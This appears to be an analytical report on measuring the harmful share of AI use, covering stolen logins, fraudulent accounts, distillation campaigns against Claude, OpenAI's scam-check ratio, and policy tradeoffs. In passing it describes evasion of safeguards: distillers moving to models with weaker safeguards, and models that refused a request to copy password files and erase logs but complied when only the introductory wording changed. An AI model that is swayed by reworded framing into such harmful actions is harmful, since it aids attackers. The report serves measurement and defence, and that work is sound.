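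Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens is true only if general Google logins count as AI-related. Google uses the same login for Gemini as for its other services. Google tokens were on 71% of the machines and Anthropic tokens on 7%. The logs were also a free sample that vendors use to attract subscribers, so they may not resemble the ones criminals pay for.

### Why a leaked login is not an abused account

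In this invented example, a seller advertises a million logins for a chatbot.

| What remains | Number |
|---|---|
| Logins the seller advertises | 1,000,000 |
| Records that actually exist | 600,000 |
| Different accounts, after removing duplicates | 250,000 |
| Accounts that are still open | 200,000 |
| Accounts whose stolen login still works | 60,000 |
| Accounts that an intruder enters | 6,000 |

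A headline about a million stolen accounts would overstate the number of takeovers by a factor of more than 160. Nobody has published figures for all of these steps for a real batch of logins, but there is evidence that several of them matter. A seller called emirking advertised credentials as if they came from a breach of OpenAI. KELA checked the seller's samples and found every one in older infostealer records, CyberInsider reported.

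Even a stolen login that hasn't expired may not work. Okta notes that some companies watch for leaks and reset the affected accounts, while others accept connections only from approved network addresses. Many buyers may also never try the chatbot login, because they are after the bank password in the same log.

Researchers can't count stolen logins that thieves keep to themselves. A takeover can also do harm without adding harmful conversations to the provider's records, because an intruder who only reads the account's history sends no prompts for a classifier to flag. eSentire, a security firm that found criminals advertising paid ChatGPT accounts, warns that a heavy user's account can expose years of prompts and files.

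Counting advertisements on criminal markets is even less reliable. One advertisement may offer thousands of accounts, several sellers may offer the same account, and an unsold account may stay listed for months. Advertisements are better evidence of what criminals want and what they charge.

Researchers can also leave decoy API keys, which give no access to anything valuable, where real ones might leak, and record every attempt to use them. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these keys, so false positives are rare. If people tried 30 of 200 decoys within a week, the researchers would know that about 15% of keys exposed in that place attract an attempt that quickly, but not how many real keys leak.

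### Attempted sign-ups

Figures for fraudulent registration usually count attempts. Schematical's *Bad Actors are scamming tokens off of AI compute providers* quotes the payments company Stripe as saying that bad actors make one in six sign-up attempts, and that Stripe's software blocked more than 3.3 million risky sign-ups in a month. If a service receives 600 attempts, 100 of them fraudulent, and blocks 90 of the fraudulent ones, 10 of its 510 new accounts will be fraudulent. That is about 2% of new accounts, compared with 17% of attempts.

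Repeated attempts by the same program can raise these figures further. OffSeq's *How fake signups drive AI fraud* describes more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with AI video services, which could have come from a few operators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Half of Customer Signups Are Now Fraudulent* reports Okta's finding that bots made 46% of registration attempts in 2024, but that figure covers customers of Okta's login platform, not just AI companies.

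### How providers connect accounts

A provider has better evidence because it can compare an account's current use with its past use and with other accounts. A login from an unfamiliar device followed by a sudden jump in traffic may mean that someone has stolen a customer's password or key, or that the customer has bought a laptop and launched a new product.

A provider can look for bulk registrations by checking for payment or device details that many accounts share. It can also look for near-identical prompts, much as Anthropic found resellers by clustering conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts with the same payment methods and usage patterns, and with coordinated timing. Anthropic traced them to researchers at DeepSeek.

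Each of these signs has innocent explanations, so providers combine them. Suppose 1 in 100 legitimate accounts shares payment details with others, and 1 in 200 sends prompts from a common template. If the two signs were independent, only 50 of a million legitimate accounts would show both. But colleagues often share both a company card and a set of prompts. In the worst case, every legitimate account that uses a template also shares payment details, and 5,000 would show both signs.

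A provider could reduce fraud by checking every new user's identity, but this would also put off honest customers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading American companies detect and prevent misuse with mixed success, and have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products. The number of fraudulent accounts therefore depends partly on how much inconvenience a company is willing to impose on honest customers.

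### Networks used for distillation

The largest published figures for fraudulent accounts concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately, using their own larger models to train smaller ones, but Anthropic objects to rivals secretly using Claude's answers this way on a large scale.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September it described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days.

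| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. The totals also depend on when Anthropic counted. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a figure less than a fifth of Anthropic's September figure. Alibaba may have sent much more traffic after the first count, or Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba.

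Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. This is a much stronger basis than guessing from the prompts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the underlying records.

Accounts are harder to count by company than exchanges are. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so adding up each company's accounts would count some of them more than once. In an earlier case, one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so it would have been wrong to count all of its traffic as distillation.

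Some of the exchanges also began with people who didn't know their requests were going to Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers to customers as the work of its own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a particular person. That request could count as surveillance, distillation or both.

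### Whether distillation counts as harm

A typical distillation prompt looks like a harmless request from an ordinary user. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, says that distillation doesn't usually put average users at risk and mainly endangers the companies that develop and sell models. Anthropic argues that the public is at risk too, because a copied model can have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

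Distillation is common. According to LawAI, Elon Musk testified that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. Anthropic's concern about missing safeguards is reasonable, but the damage would come later, from what people did with the copied model. An exchange used for distillation is therefore much better evidence of a policy violation than of real-world harm.

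### The claimed fall of 90% to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new defenses have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. The measure is "reasoning tokens", the short pieces of text that make up Claude's working before it answers. Distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

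The two ends of this range differ by a factor of ten. If distillers used to extract a billion reasoning tokens a day, they would now extract 100 million at one end and 10 million at the other.

The claim also covers only part of what distillers can collect. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes Anthropic's test of how useful the full reasoning is for training. A model trained on it scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The full reasoning is clearly more useful, but a rival may still benefit from the summaries and final answers.

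To estimate the fall, Anthropic has to know which accounts belong to distillers before and after the change. Suppose the distillers it knows about used to extract 1,000 units of data and now extract 10, but other distillers now extract 300 units through accounts it hasn't identified. Anthropic would measure a fall of 99%, but the real fall would be 69%.

Distillers can also switch models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because Zhipu's staff judged that those two models had weaker safeguards.

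Harvested data could fall by 99% without violations falling by as much. If distillers sent just as many requests but Claude stopped revealing its reasoning, they would harvest far less data, but the number of violating requests would stay the same. Anthropic has also reduced the traffic itself. 许 reports that it banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away paid requests amounting to trillions of tokens. To show the effect on the harmful share, Anthropic would have to publish the number of distillation requests and the total number of requests, both before and after these measures.

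### What happens to the harmful share

When a thief uses a stolen API key, the abuse appears in the provider's records under a legitimate customer's account. Suppose a company sends 100,000 ordinary requests, and a thief uses its key to send 2,000 more as part of an attack. About 2% of the account's requests are harmful. If the provider labels the whole account abusive and counts everything it sent, it will report 102,000 harmful requests, 51 times the true number.

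When one person registers accounts in bulk, counting abusive accounts overstates the number of offenders. If one operator controls 20,000 of a service's million accounts, 2% of accounts are abusive, but they all belong to one of roughly 980,000 users. The 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 could belong to far fewer people.

Resale can hide many users behind one account. Anthropic found an account that a reseller was using to relay messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Counting by account would treat all of these customers as one user and attribute the virus research to all of them or none.

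Reading the prompts doesn't solve the problems of counting stolen, resold and fraudulent accounts. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that advertised real people. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Anthropic says that the instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money.

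For a service with a million exchanges, the harmful share might therefore look like this. The figures are invented.

| What the provider counts | Exchanges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests whose text is plainly harmful | 100 | 0.01% |
| The same, plus distillation | 16,100 | 1.6% |
| The same, plus ordinary use through resellers | 26,100 | 2.6% |

Most of the exchanges in the last two rows would look ordinary to a person reading them. Many of the resellers' customers may be breaking a rule only because of the country they live in.

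## Whether a ratio of helpful to harmful use can guide policy

A dual-use ratio is the number of helpful uses for each harmful use within one domain. For fraud, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams.

### What OpenAI has published about the scam ratio

People use ChatGPT to check for scams, typically by pasting in a suspicious text message and asking whether it is a scam. OpenAI says this happens millions of times a month, and that for every scam operation in its October report, it also saw the model help people correctly identify that scam.

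OpenAI did not publish a method, a definition of either kind of use or a margin of error. The most detailed account is a talk by Jack Stubbs, who leads the company's work on scams. In the transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), he said the estimate came from analysis done "over the last couple of weeks" and compared numbers of interactions. He then restated it as three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from the week before, also compared people with attempts. The wording changed again in OpenAI's recap of the talk and in a report by Scripps News.

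| Version | Helpful side | Harmful side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October report | Uses to identify scams | Uses for scams | Up to 3 |
| Talk | Scam-detection interactions | Interactions with scammers | Up to 3 |
| Talk, restated, and newsletter | People protecting themselves | Attempts by scammers | 3 |
| Recap of the talk | Scam-detection interactions | Attempts by scammers | 3 |
| Scripps News | Uses to identify scams | Uses to create scams | 3 |

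The last three versions drop the words "up to", which turns an upper limit into an estimate. A true ratio of 2 or even 1 would be consistent with "up to 3".

The ratio of helpful to harmful use also depends on whether we count messages or people. Suppose three million people each send an AI model five messages to check a possible scam, while 20,000 scammers each send it 250 messages. The ratio is 3 to 1 in messages (15 million to 5 million) and 150 to 1 in people.

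The 15 million in that example comes from the newsletter, which gives it as the approximate number of messages a month that come from scam checks. OpenAI has not said whether the ratio also refers to messages, but if it does, scammers sent at least 5 million a month. ChatGPT handled about 90 billion messages a month at the time, so scam checks would be about 0.017% of messages and scammers' messages at least about 0.006%.

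Scam checks are also easier to detect than scams. People who run a scam check usually say so, but scammers mostly ask for translations, and OpenAI acknowledges that a meaningful share of malicious activity consists of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Suppose OpenAI detects 90% of scam checks but only 30% of scammers' messages. If it detected 15 million checks and 5 million scam messages, there would really be about 16.7 million of each, and the true ratio would be 1 to 1 rather than 3 to 1.

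Some messages are hard to classify as helpful or harmful. A scam center in Myanmar used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places. Those requests came from scammers, but they weren't attempts to deceive anyone. A scammer could also paste in a draft and ask whether it looks like a scam, which would probably count as a scam check. A Nigerian operation did something similar when it asked ChatGPT to review its proposed advertisements against a platform's public rules.

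OpenAI has not updated the figure in its later publications on scams. The summary and scam cases in its February 2026 threat report contain no ratio, and neither does its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July. Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, a later interview with Stubbs, includes none either. The only published estimate is therefore more than a year old and came from a few weeks' analysis.

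### What a policy needs to know

Even a perfectly measured ratio would only compare numbers of uses. A policymaker needs to know whether the good outweighs the damage:

net benefit = (helpful uses × uplift × benefit) − (harmful uses × uplift × damage).

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than they would have without it, and it can differ between scammers and the people checking for scams. Suppose a scam would cost its target $1,000, and checking with ChatGPT lowers the chance that the target pays by five percentage points. Each check then prevents $50 of losses on average. Suppose also that each use by a scammer supports a fraud that takes $500, and that AI is responsible for a tenth of that. Each such use then adds $50 of losses. If the fraud takes $4,000 instead, each use adds $400.

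Here is the result for each scam use at a fixed ratio of 3 to 1.

| Damage added by one scam use | Loss averted by three checks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $150 | $100 |
| $150 | $150 | $0 |
| $400 | $150 | −$250 |

Helpful use outweighs harmful use only if the ratio of helpful to harmful uses exceeds the added damage per harmful use divided by the added benefit per helpful use. At $400, ChatGPT would break even with eight checks for every scam use.

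All these dollar values are invented, and known totals don't help much in choosing between them. With 5 million scam messages a month, $50 each would come to $3 billion a year and $400 each to $24 billion. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an industry body that OpenAI has joined, estimated that scams cost people in 42 countries $442 billion in a year, which is easily large enough to include either figure.

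Uplift is especially uncertain. OpenAI says most of the scammers it caught used AI to do familiar things faster, and a scammer who loses access to ChatGPT can use another translation tool. The uplift from a scam check may also be small, because someone suspicious enough to ask is already less likely to pay, and some of these people would otherwise have asked a relative or their bank.

The average benefit also has to account for mistakes. Suppose 100 people check real scams. Ten would have paid $1,000 and now don't, but two who would have ignored the message pay $1,000 because ChatGPT wrongly reassured them. The checks avert a net $8,000, or $80 per check, instead of $100 without the mistakes. OpenAI's statement that the model correctly identified a scam from every operation doesn't show how often it was wrong.

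### Uneven damage

Critics of a ratio can point out that the output of one scammer's request may reach thousands of people, while a request to check for a scam usually protects one person. One Cambodian operation sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers. It also staged group chats in which half a dozen supposed investors encouraged one another, and it translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

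Suppose one request produces a text that goes to 10,000 phones, two recipients lose $1,000 each, and a tenth of the loss is attributable to AI. That request adds $200 of damage, enough to outweigh three checks.

A defender of the ratio can reply that many of a scammer's requests reach nobody. If three in four are about rotas and accounts and do no damage, the average damage per request falls to $50, and the net benefit is positive again. The formula can account for differences in reach if someone measures the average damage. But even administrative requests aren't always harmless. In the operation that OpenAI described in July 2026, some users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

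Averages are a much less reliable guide to policy when a few uses cause most of the damage. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm from computer crime. In a hypothetical case with 999 helpful uses for each harmful one, the ratio would not show how much damage the harmful use causes.

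| Kind of use | Number of uses | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 999,000 | $10 | $10.0 million |
| Harmful, ordinary | 999 | −$100 | −$0.1 million |
| Harmful, catastrophic | 1 | −$50 million | −$50 million |

The net result is a loss of about $40 million. An analyst who studied a random sample of 10,000 uses would have a 99% chance of missing the catastrophic one, and if they missed it, they would conclude that the service did about $10 million of good.

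Helpful use can also have rare, extreme results. A programmer who uses AI to repair a flaw in widely used software might prevent a $50 million attack, and the same sample would probably miss that use too. Such cases make the ratio even less informative, because neither the total benefit nor the total harm would then depend much on the number of uses.

The objection is weaker for ordinary consumer scams. A victim can lose only what they have or can borrow, so the harm from a single request is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of millions of checks. The harm from attacks on hospitals or power supplies has no such limit.

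### Average use and the use that a rule changes

Policymakers usually have to decide whether to adopt a particular rule, and rarely whether to keep or abolish ChatGPT, so the use that matters is the use the rule would stop. Economists call this the marginal use, and its ratio of helpful to harmful use can be very different from the average.

Suppose people use a service 15 million times a month to check whether something is a scam and 5 million times a month to help carry out scams. One proposed rule would limit bulk translation by new accounts. Another would make the model refuse any request that contains the text of a scam.

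| | Limit bulk translation | Refuse text from scams |
|---|---|---|
| Scam checks stopped | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Scam uses stopped | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Net benefit of the rule if a scam use adds $50 | $20 million | −$95 million |
| Net benefit of the rule if a scam use adds $400 | $195 million | −$60 million |

The overall ratio is 3 to 1 in both cases, but the first rule stops five scam uses for every check, while the second stops 20 checks for every scam use. With each check worth $50, the first rule is worth adopting and the second is not, under either damage figure. The policymaker can therefore make both decisions without knowing whether the service does more good than harm overall.

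These figures assume that people who are stopped don't switch to another model. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that it isn't practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because they can run open models that are already good enough for many purposes. If 80% of the scam uses stopped by the first rule continued on other models, the rule would prevent only 100,000. At $50 each, that would save $5 million, which equals the value of the lost checks.

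Rescorla concludes that managing this risk requires attention to the downstream effects of misuse. For scams, this could mean banks delaying suspicious payments or messaging services closing accounts. OpenAI's July case began with a lead from WhatsApp.

To estimate marginal use, a provider could apply a rule to a random sample of its accounts for a month and compare them with the rest. This would show how much of each kind of use the rule stopped on that service, but not how much moved to other services.

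### The best case for using ratios

Threat intelligence reports describe only harmful operations, so someone who reads nothing else could conclude that ChatGPT mainly helps scammers. Even a rough ratio of helpful to harmful use corrects that impression, because it also counts the people who use ChatGPT for protection against scams.

Policymakers have to weigh benefits against harms even when no one has counted them. A legislator who bans a feature after reading about one terrible case is assuming something about how many people use it well. A published ratio at least makes that assumption explicit, so others can challenge it.

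A very large ratio can show that a service does more good than harm without precise values for the benefit and damage of each use. If each check averts $50 of damage and the ratio is 3 to 1, the service does more good than harm only if the average scam use adds less than $150 of damage. At 1,000 to 1, the limit is $50,000. If nobody can describe a plausible way for the average harmful use in that domain to do that much damage, the exact values hardly matter.

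Stubbs also argues that giving everyone an easy way to check for scams will prevent far more harm than any number of bans. That could well be true. According to a September 2025 survey reported in OpenAI's newsletter, 36% of American adults had used AI to help spot a scam, but only 16% of older Americans had. Many more people could therefore run such checks, and OpenAI has begun working with AARP, an organization for older Americans, to train older people to run them.

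But the present ratio can't show what more checks or more bans would achieve, which is what the argument is about. A better test would be to offer the training to a random half of a large group and compare how much money each half loses to scams over the next year.

The case for guiding policy by ratios is therefore strongest when each harmful use does limited damage, helpful uses outnumber harmful ones by hundreds or thousands to one, and the provider has published how it counted. The scam estimate meets only the first condition.

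### What bitcoin and Tor show about definitions

Researchers have spent years estimating the harmful share of two other technologies, and their results differ enormously.

Bitcoin transactions are public but don't include the names of the people making them. In *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) began mainly with users whose bitcoin the authorities had seized. They then identified other probable offenders by looking for groups of users who traded mostly with each other and, separately, for telltale behavior such as efforts to conceal transactions.

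| Unit | Share associated with illegal activity |
|---|---|
| Users | 26% |
| Transactions | 46% |
| Dollar value of transactions | 23% |
| Bitcoin held | 49% |

The illegal share of transactions is twice the illegal share of dollar value, which implies that the average illegal transaction was about a third of the size of the average legal one. A "user" here is a group of addresses that the researchers could link, so someone with two unlinked wallets would count twice.

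Makarov and Schoar (2022), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, put illegal transactions at less than 3% of total volume, or $2.4 billion in 2020. Foley and colleagues had estimated far more, $76 billion a year.

Some of the difference could be a real change, since the earlier study's data end in April 2017, but the methods also differ. Makarov and Schoar used public and proprietary records to link addresses to real entities, so they could miss offenders nobody had identified. Foley and colleagues also tried to estimate the unidentified offenders, and their total was several times what they could observe through known illegal marketplaces. Their method can detect more crime, but it can also count innocent people as criminals if they trade or hide their transactions in similar ways.

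The share also depends on what the denominator includes. MIT Sloan reports Makarov and Schoar's finding that 80% of bitcoin volume in an average week can be traced to exchanges, where people buy and sell the currency. If an analyst studying how people pay for things with bitcoin excluded that 80%, and none of it was illegal, an illegal share of 3% would become 15%.

Foley and colleagues also found that the illegal share had fallen since 2016 while the amount of illegal activity kept growing. They attribute the decline partly to a surge of mainstream and speculative interest, which added legal transactions, and partly to newer currencies that hide their users better. A regulator who looked only at the share might have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

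Tor is a network that hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through several volunteers' computers. It also hosts onion services, which are sites reachable only through Tor. Eric Jardine, Andrew Lindner and Gareth Owenson estimated in 2020 that about 6.7% of Tor's users visited onion services on an average day. They treated those visits as probably illicit and visits to the ordinary web as probably legitimate.

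The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, replied that this assumption was flawed. Facebook and news organizations such as the BBC and The New York Times run onion services too, so that people can reach them privately or despite censorship. The criticism is fair, but the true share could still be 6.7% or higher, because people can also use Tor to commit crimes on ordinary websites.

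An earlier study by Daniel Moore and Thomas Rid counted sites instead of users and classified 1,547 of 2,723 active onion sites (57%) as illicit. If visitors to onion sites were divided in the same proportion, illicit visitors would be about 3.8% of Tor's users (57% of 6.7%). But a drug market with 100,000 customers and an abandoned page with none each count as one site, so the real figure could be very different.

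Neither the 57% nor the 6.7% shows what a restriction on Tor would do. Jardine and colleagues found that about 7.8% of Tor users in politically free countries visited onion services, compared with about 4.8% in unfree ones. The same restriction could therefore affect quite different uses in different places, as with the marginal use of ChatGPT.

### Decisions that shares can improve

A provider that wants to block harmful requests has to decide how suspicious a request must be. Blocking makes sense when

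chance that the request is harmful × damage prevented > chance that it is harmless × cost of a wrong block.

Suppose a wrong block costs a legitimate user $5 of time and trouble. If letting a scam request through adds $50 of damage, the provider should block requests with more than a 9.1% chance of being harmful. If the added damage is $400, the threshold falls to 1.2%.

The harmful share affects that chance. The table assumes one million translation requests and a classifier that flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones.

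| Harmful share | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Chance that a flagged request is harmful | Block at $50? | Block at $400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | No | Yes |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | No | No |

A rough estimate of the share is enough to tell these cases apart. In the table, the provider would block about 11 harmless requests for each harmful one at a share of 0.1%, and about 111 at 0.01%. The share has to describe the requests the classifier will handle, so a figure for all of ChatGPT would be the wrong input for a rule about translation.

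Linder and colleagues give a more detailed way to decide which computer security requests a model should refuse. They rate each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much technical expertise the answer demonstrates
- how much the answer could help a defender
- how often legitimate users make such requests

Only the last of these is about frequency. The ratings don't depend on users' stated intentions, since attackers can lie. In one test, the researchers asked models to copy files from a company's cloud storage if their names suggested passwords, and to erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused one version of the request and complied with another that differed only in its introductory text.

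In this framework, a request that is expected to be common has more value to defenders as a group, and one that is expected to be rare is more likely to come from an attacker. Experts supplied the ratings, and a provider could replace their guesses about frequency with measured shares. But the framework rates one request at a time, so Linder and colleagues say providers also need controls that link requests.

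Shares can also help a provider direct its investigators, as long as the provider considers severity too. Suppose 5% of the conversations in one queue are harmful and add $50 of damage each, while 0.5% of those in another are harmful and add $5,000 each. An investigator who reads the same number of conversations from each queue will find ten times as many harmful ones in the first. But each conversation they read will account for $25 of damage on average in the second queue, compared with $2.50 in the first.

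The method has to stay fixed for the ratio to track trends, and the provider should publish both counts as well as the ratio. If OpenAI's training doubled the number of scam checks, the ratio would rise from 3 to 6 even if scammers' use stayed the same. That would be good news about protection, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI had become better at stopping scams.

### Releasing models with severe risks

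The share of harmful use measured on earlier models is weak evidence when a company is deciding whether to release a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Nobody outside the company has used the new model yet, and the old figures come from less capable models. If an older model could not help a beginner attack a power grid and the new one can, the share of people who ask for that help might stay the same while the expected damage rises greatly.

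Suppose one conversation in ten million comes from someone trying to cause such an attack. A provider with a billion conversations a month would have 100 such conversations a month. If the old model did not raise each attempt's chance of success and the new one raises it by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of additional attacks would rise from zero to about one every ten months, while the harmful share of conversations would stay at 0.00001%.

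Tests of the model itself are more useful here because they provide evidence about uplift. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests whether a model helps with legitimate security work while refusing to help with attacks. It distinguishes between analyzing a weakness, demonstrating that it can be exploited, and carrying out an attack. Its Task Weaponization Score measures how much a model's answer would reduce the work remaining before someone could attack.

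Testing how much of a harmful task a model will complete is more informative than counting refusals, because a model that refuses nine requests out of ten might still do nearly all the work on the tenth. But a test can't show how many people will make each request, or how many attackers have the skill to complete the remaining steps. A release decision needs evidence about capabilities, safeguards and possible attackers, and past usage can provide evidence only about the attackers.

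Experts also disagree about the overall balance in computer security. Rescorla thinks the current situation favors attackers and may do so for some time. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written for governments by an international group of experts, concluded that it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. It also found that misuse of AI for scams, fraud and non-consensual intimate images was well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms were remained limited. A ratio that counted both sides' uses but not their results would not settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

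### Giving verified professionals more access

A provider can also change the ratio through verified access, which lets people who prove that they do legitimate security work use capabilities it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI started such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a month for code that demonstrates a security flaw, 9,000 from defenders and 1,000 from attackers. Each answer to a defender is worth $20, and each answer to an attacker adds $500 of damage.

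| | Defenders' requests answered | Attackers' requests answered | Ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 to 1 | −$320,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | None | $0 |
| Answer verified users only | 6,000 | 10 | 600 to 1 | $115,000 |

The ratio is 600 to 1 because the provider requires verification. Without verification, it would return to 9 to 1, so the higher ratio is not evidence that security requests are nearly always harmless or that the provider can drop the requirement.

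Requiring proof of identity also means that defenders who can't or won't provide it lose 3,000 answers. These defenders might include students, hobbyists and volunteers who maintain free software. A provider could reduce this loss by accepting more kinds of proof, but some of the new kinds would probably be easier to fake.

The calculation also assumes that the ten answered requests from attackers do average damage. The people who steal or fake a verified identity may well be the most capable attackers. If each of those ten answers adds $20,000 of damage, the net result falls to −$80,000, although the ratio is still 600 to 1. Verification therefore works best when the provider keeps monitoring verified accounts, particularly for signs that someone else has taken them over.

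### What providers have to report

Laws in Europe and the United States already require AI companies to report some kinds of harm, but these duties cover incidents and enforcement, not the share of use that is harmful.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports could reveal a case of catastrophic misuse that a random sample would miss, but not how common fraud is, because most fraud falls far below the reporting thresholds.

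US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, but doesn't require them to search for it. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how hard each company looks.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what an analyst would need. It requires many online services that handle user content to publish how often they act against illegal content or breaches of their own rules, along with indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Online platforms and search engines must also publish their average number of monthly users in the EU. An outsider could divide enforcement actions by users, but this would give the rate of enforcement rather than the rate of harmful use.

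No similar duty covers helpful use. A company can publish a favorable ratio without explaining its method and never update it. To make such figures useful, a regulator could require any company that publishes one to state the unit, the period, both counts and the classifier's error rates, and to repeat the measurement the same way a year later.
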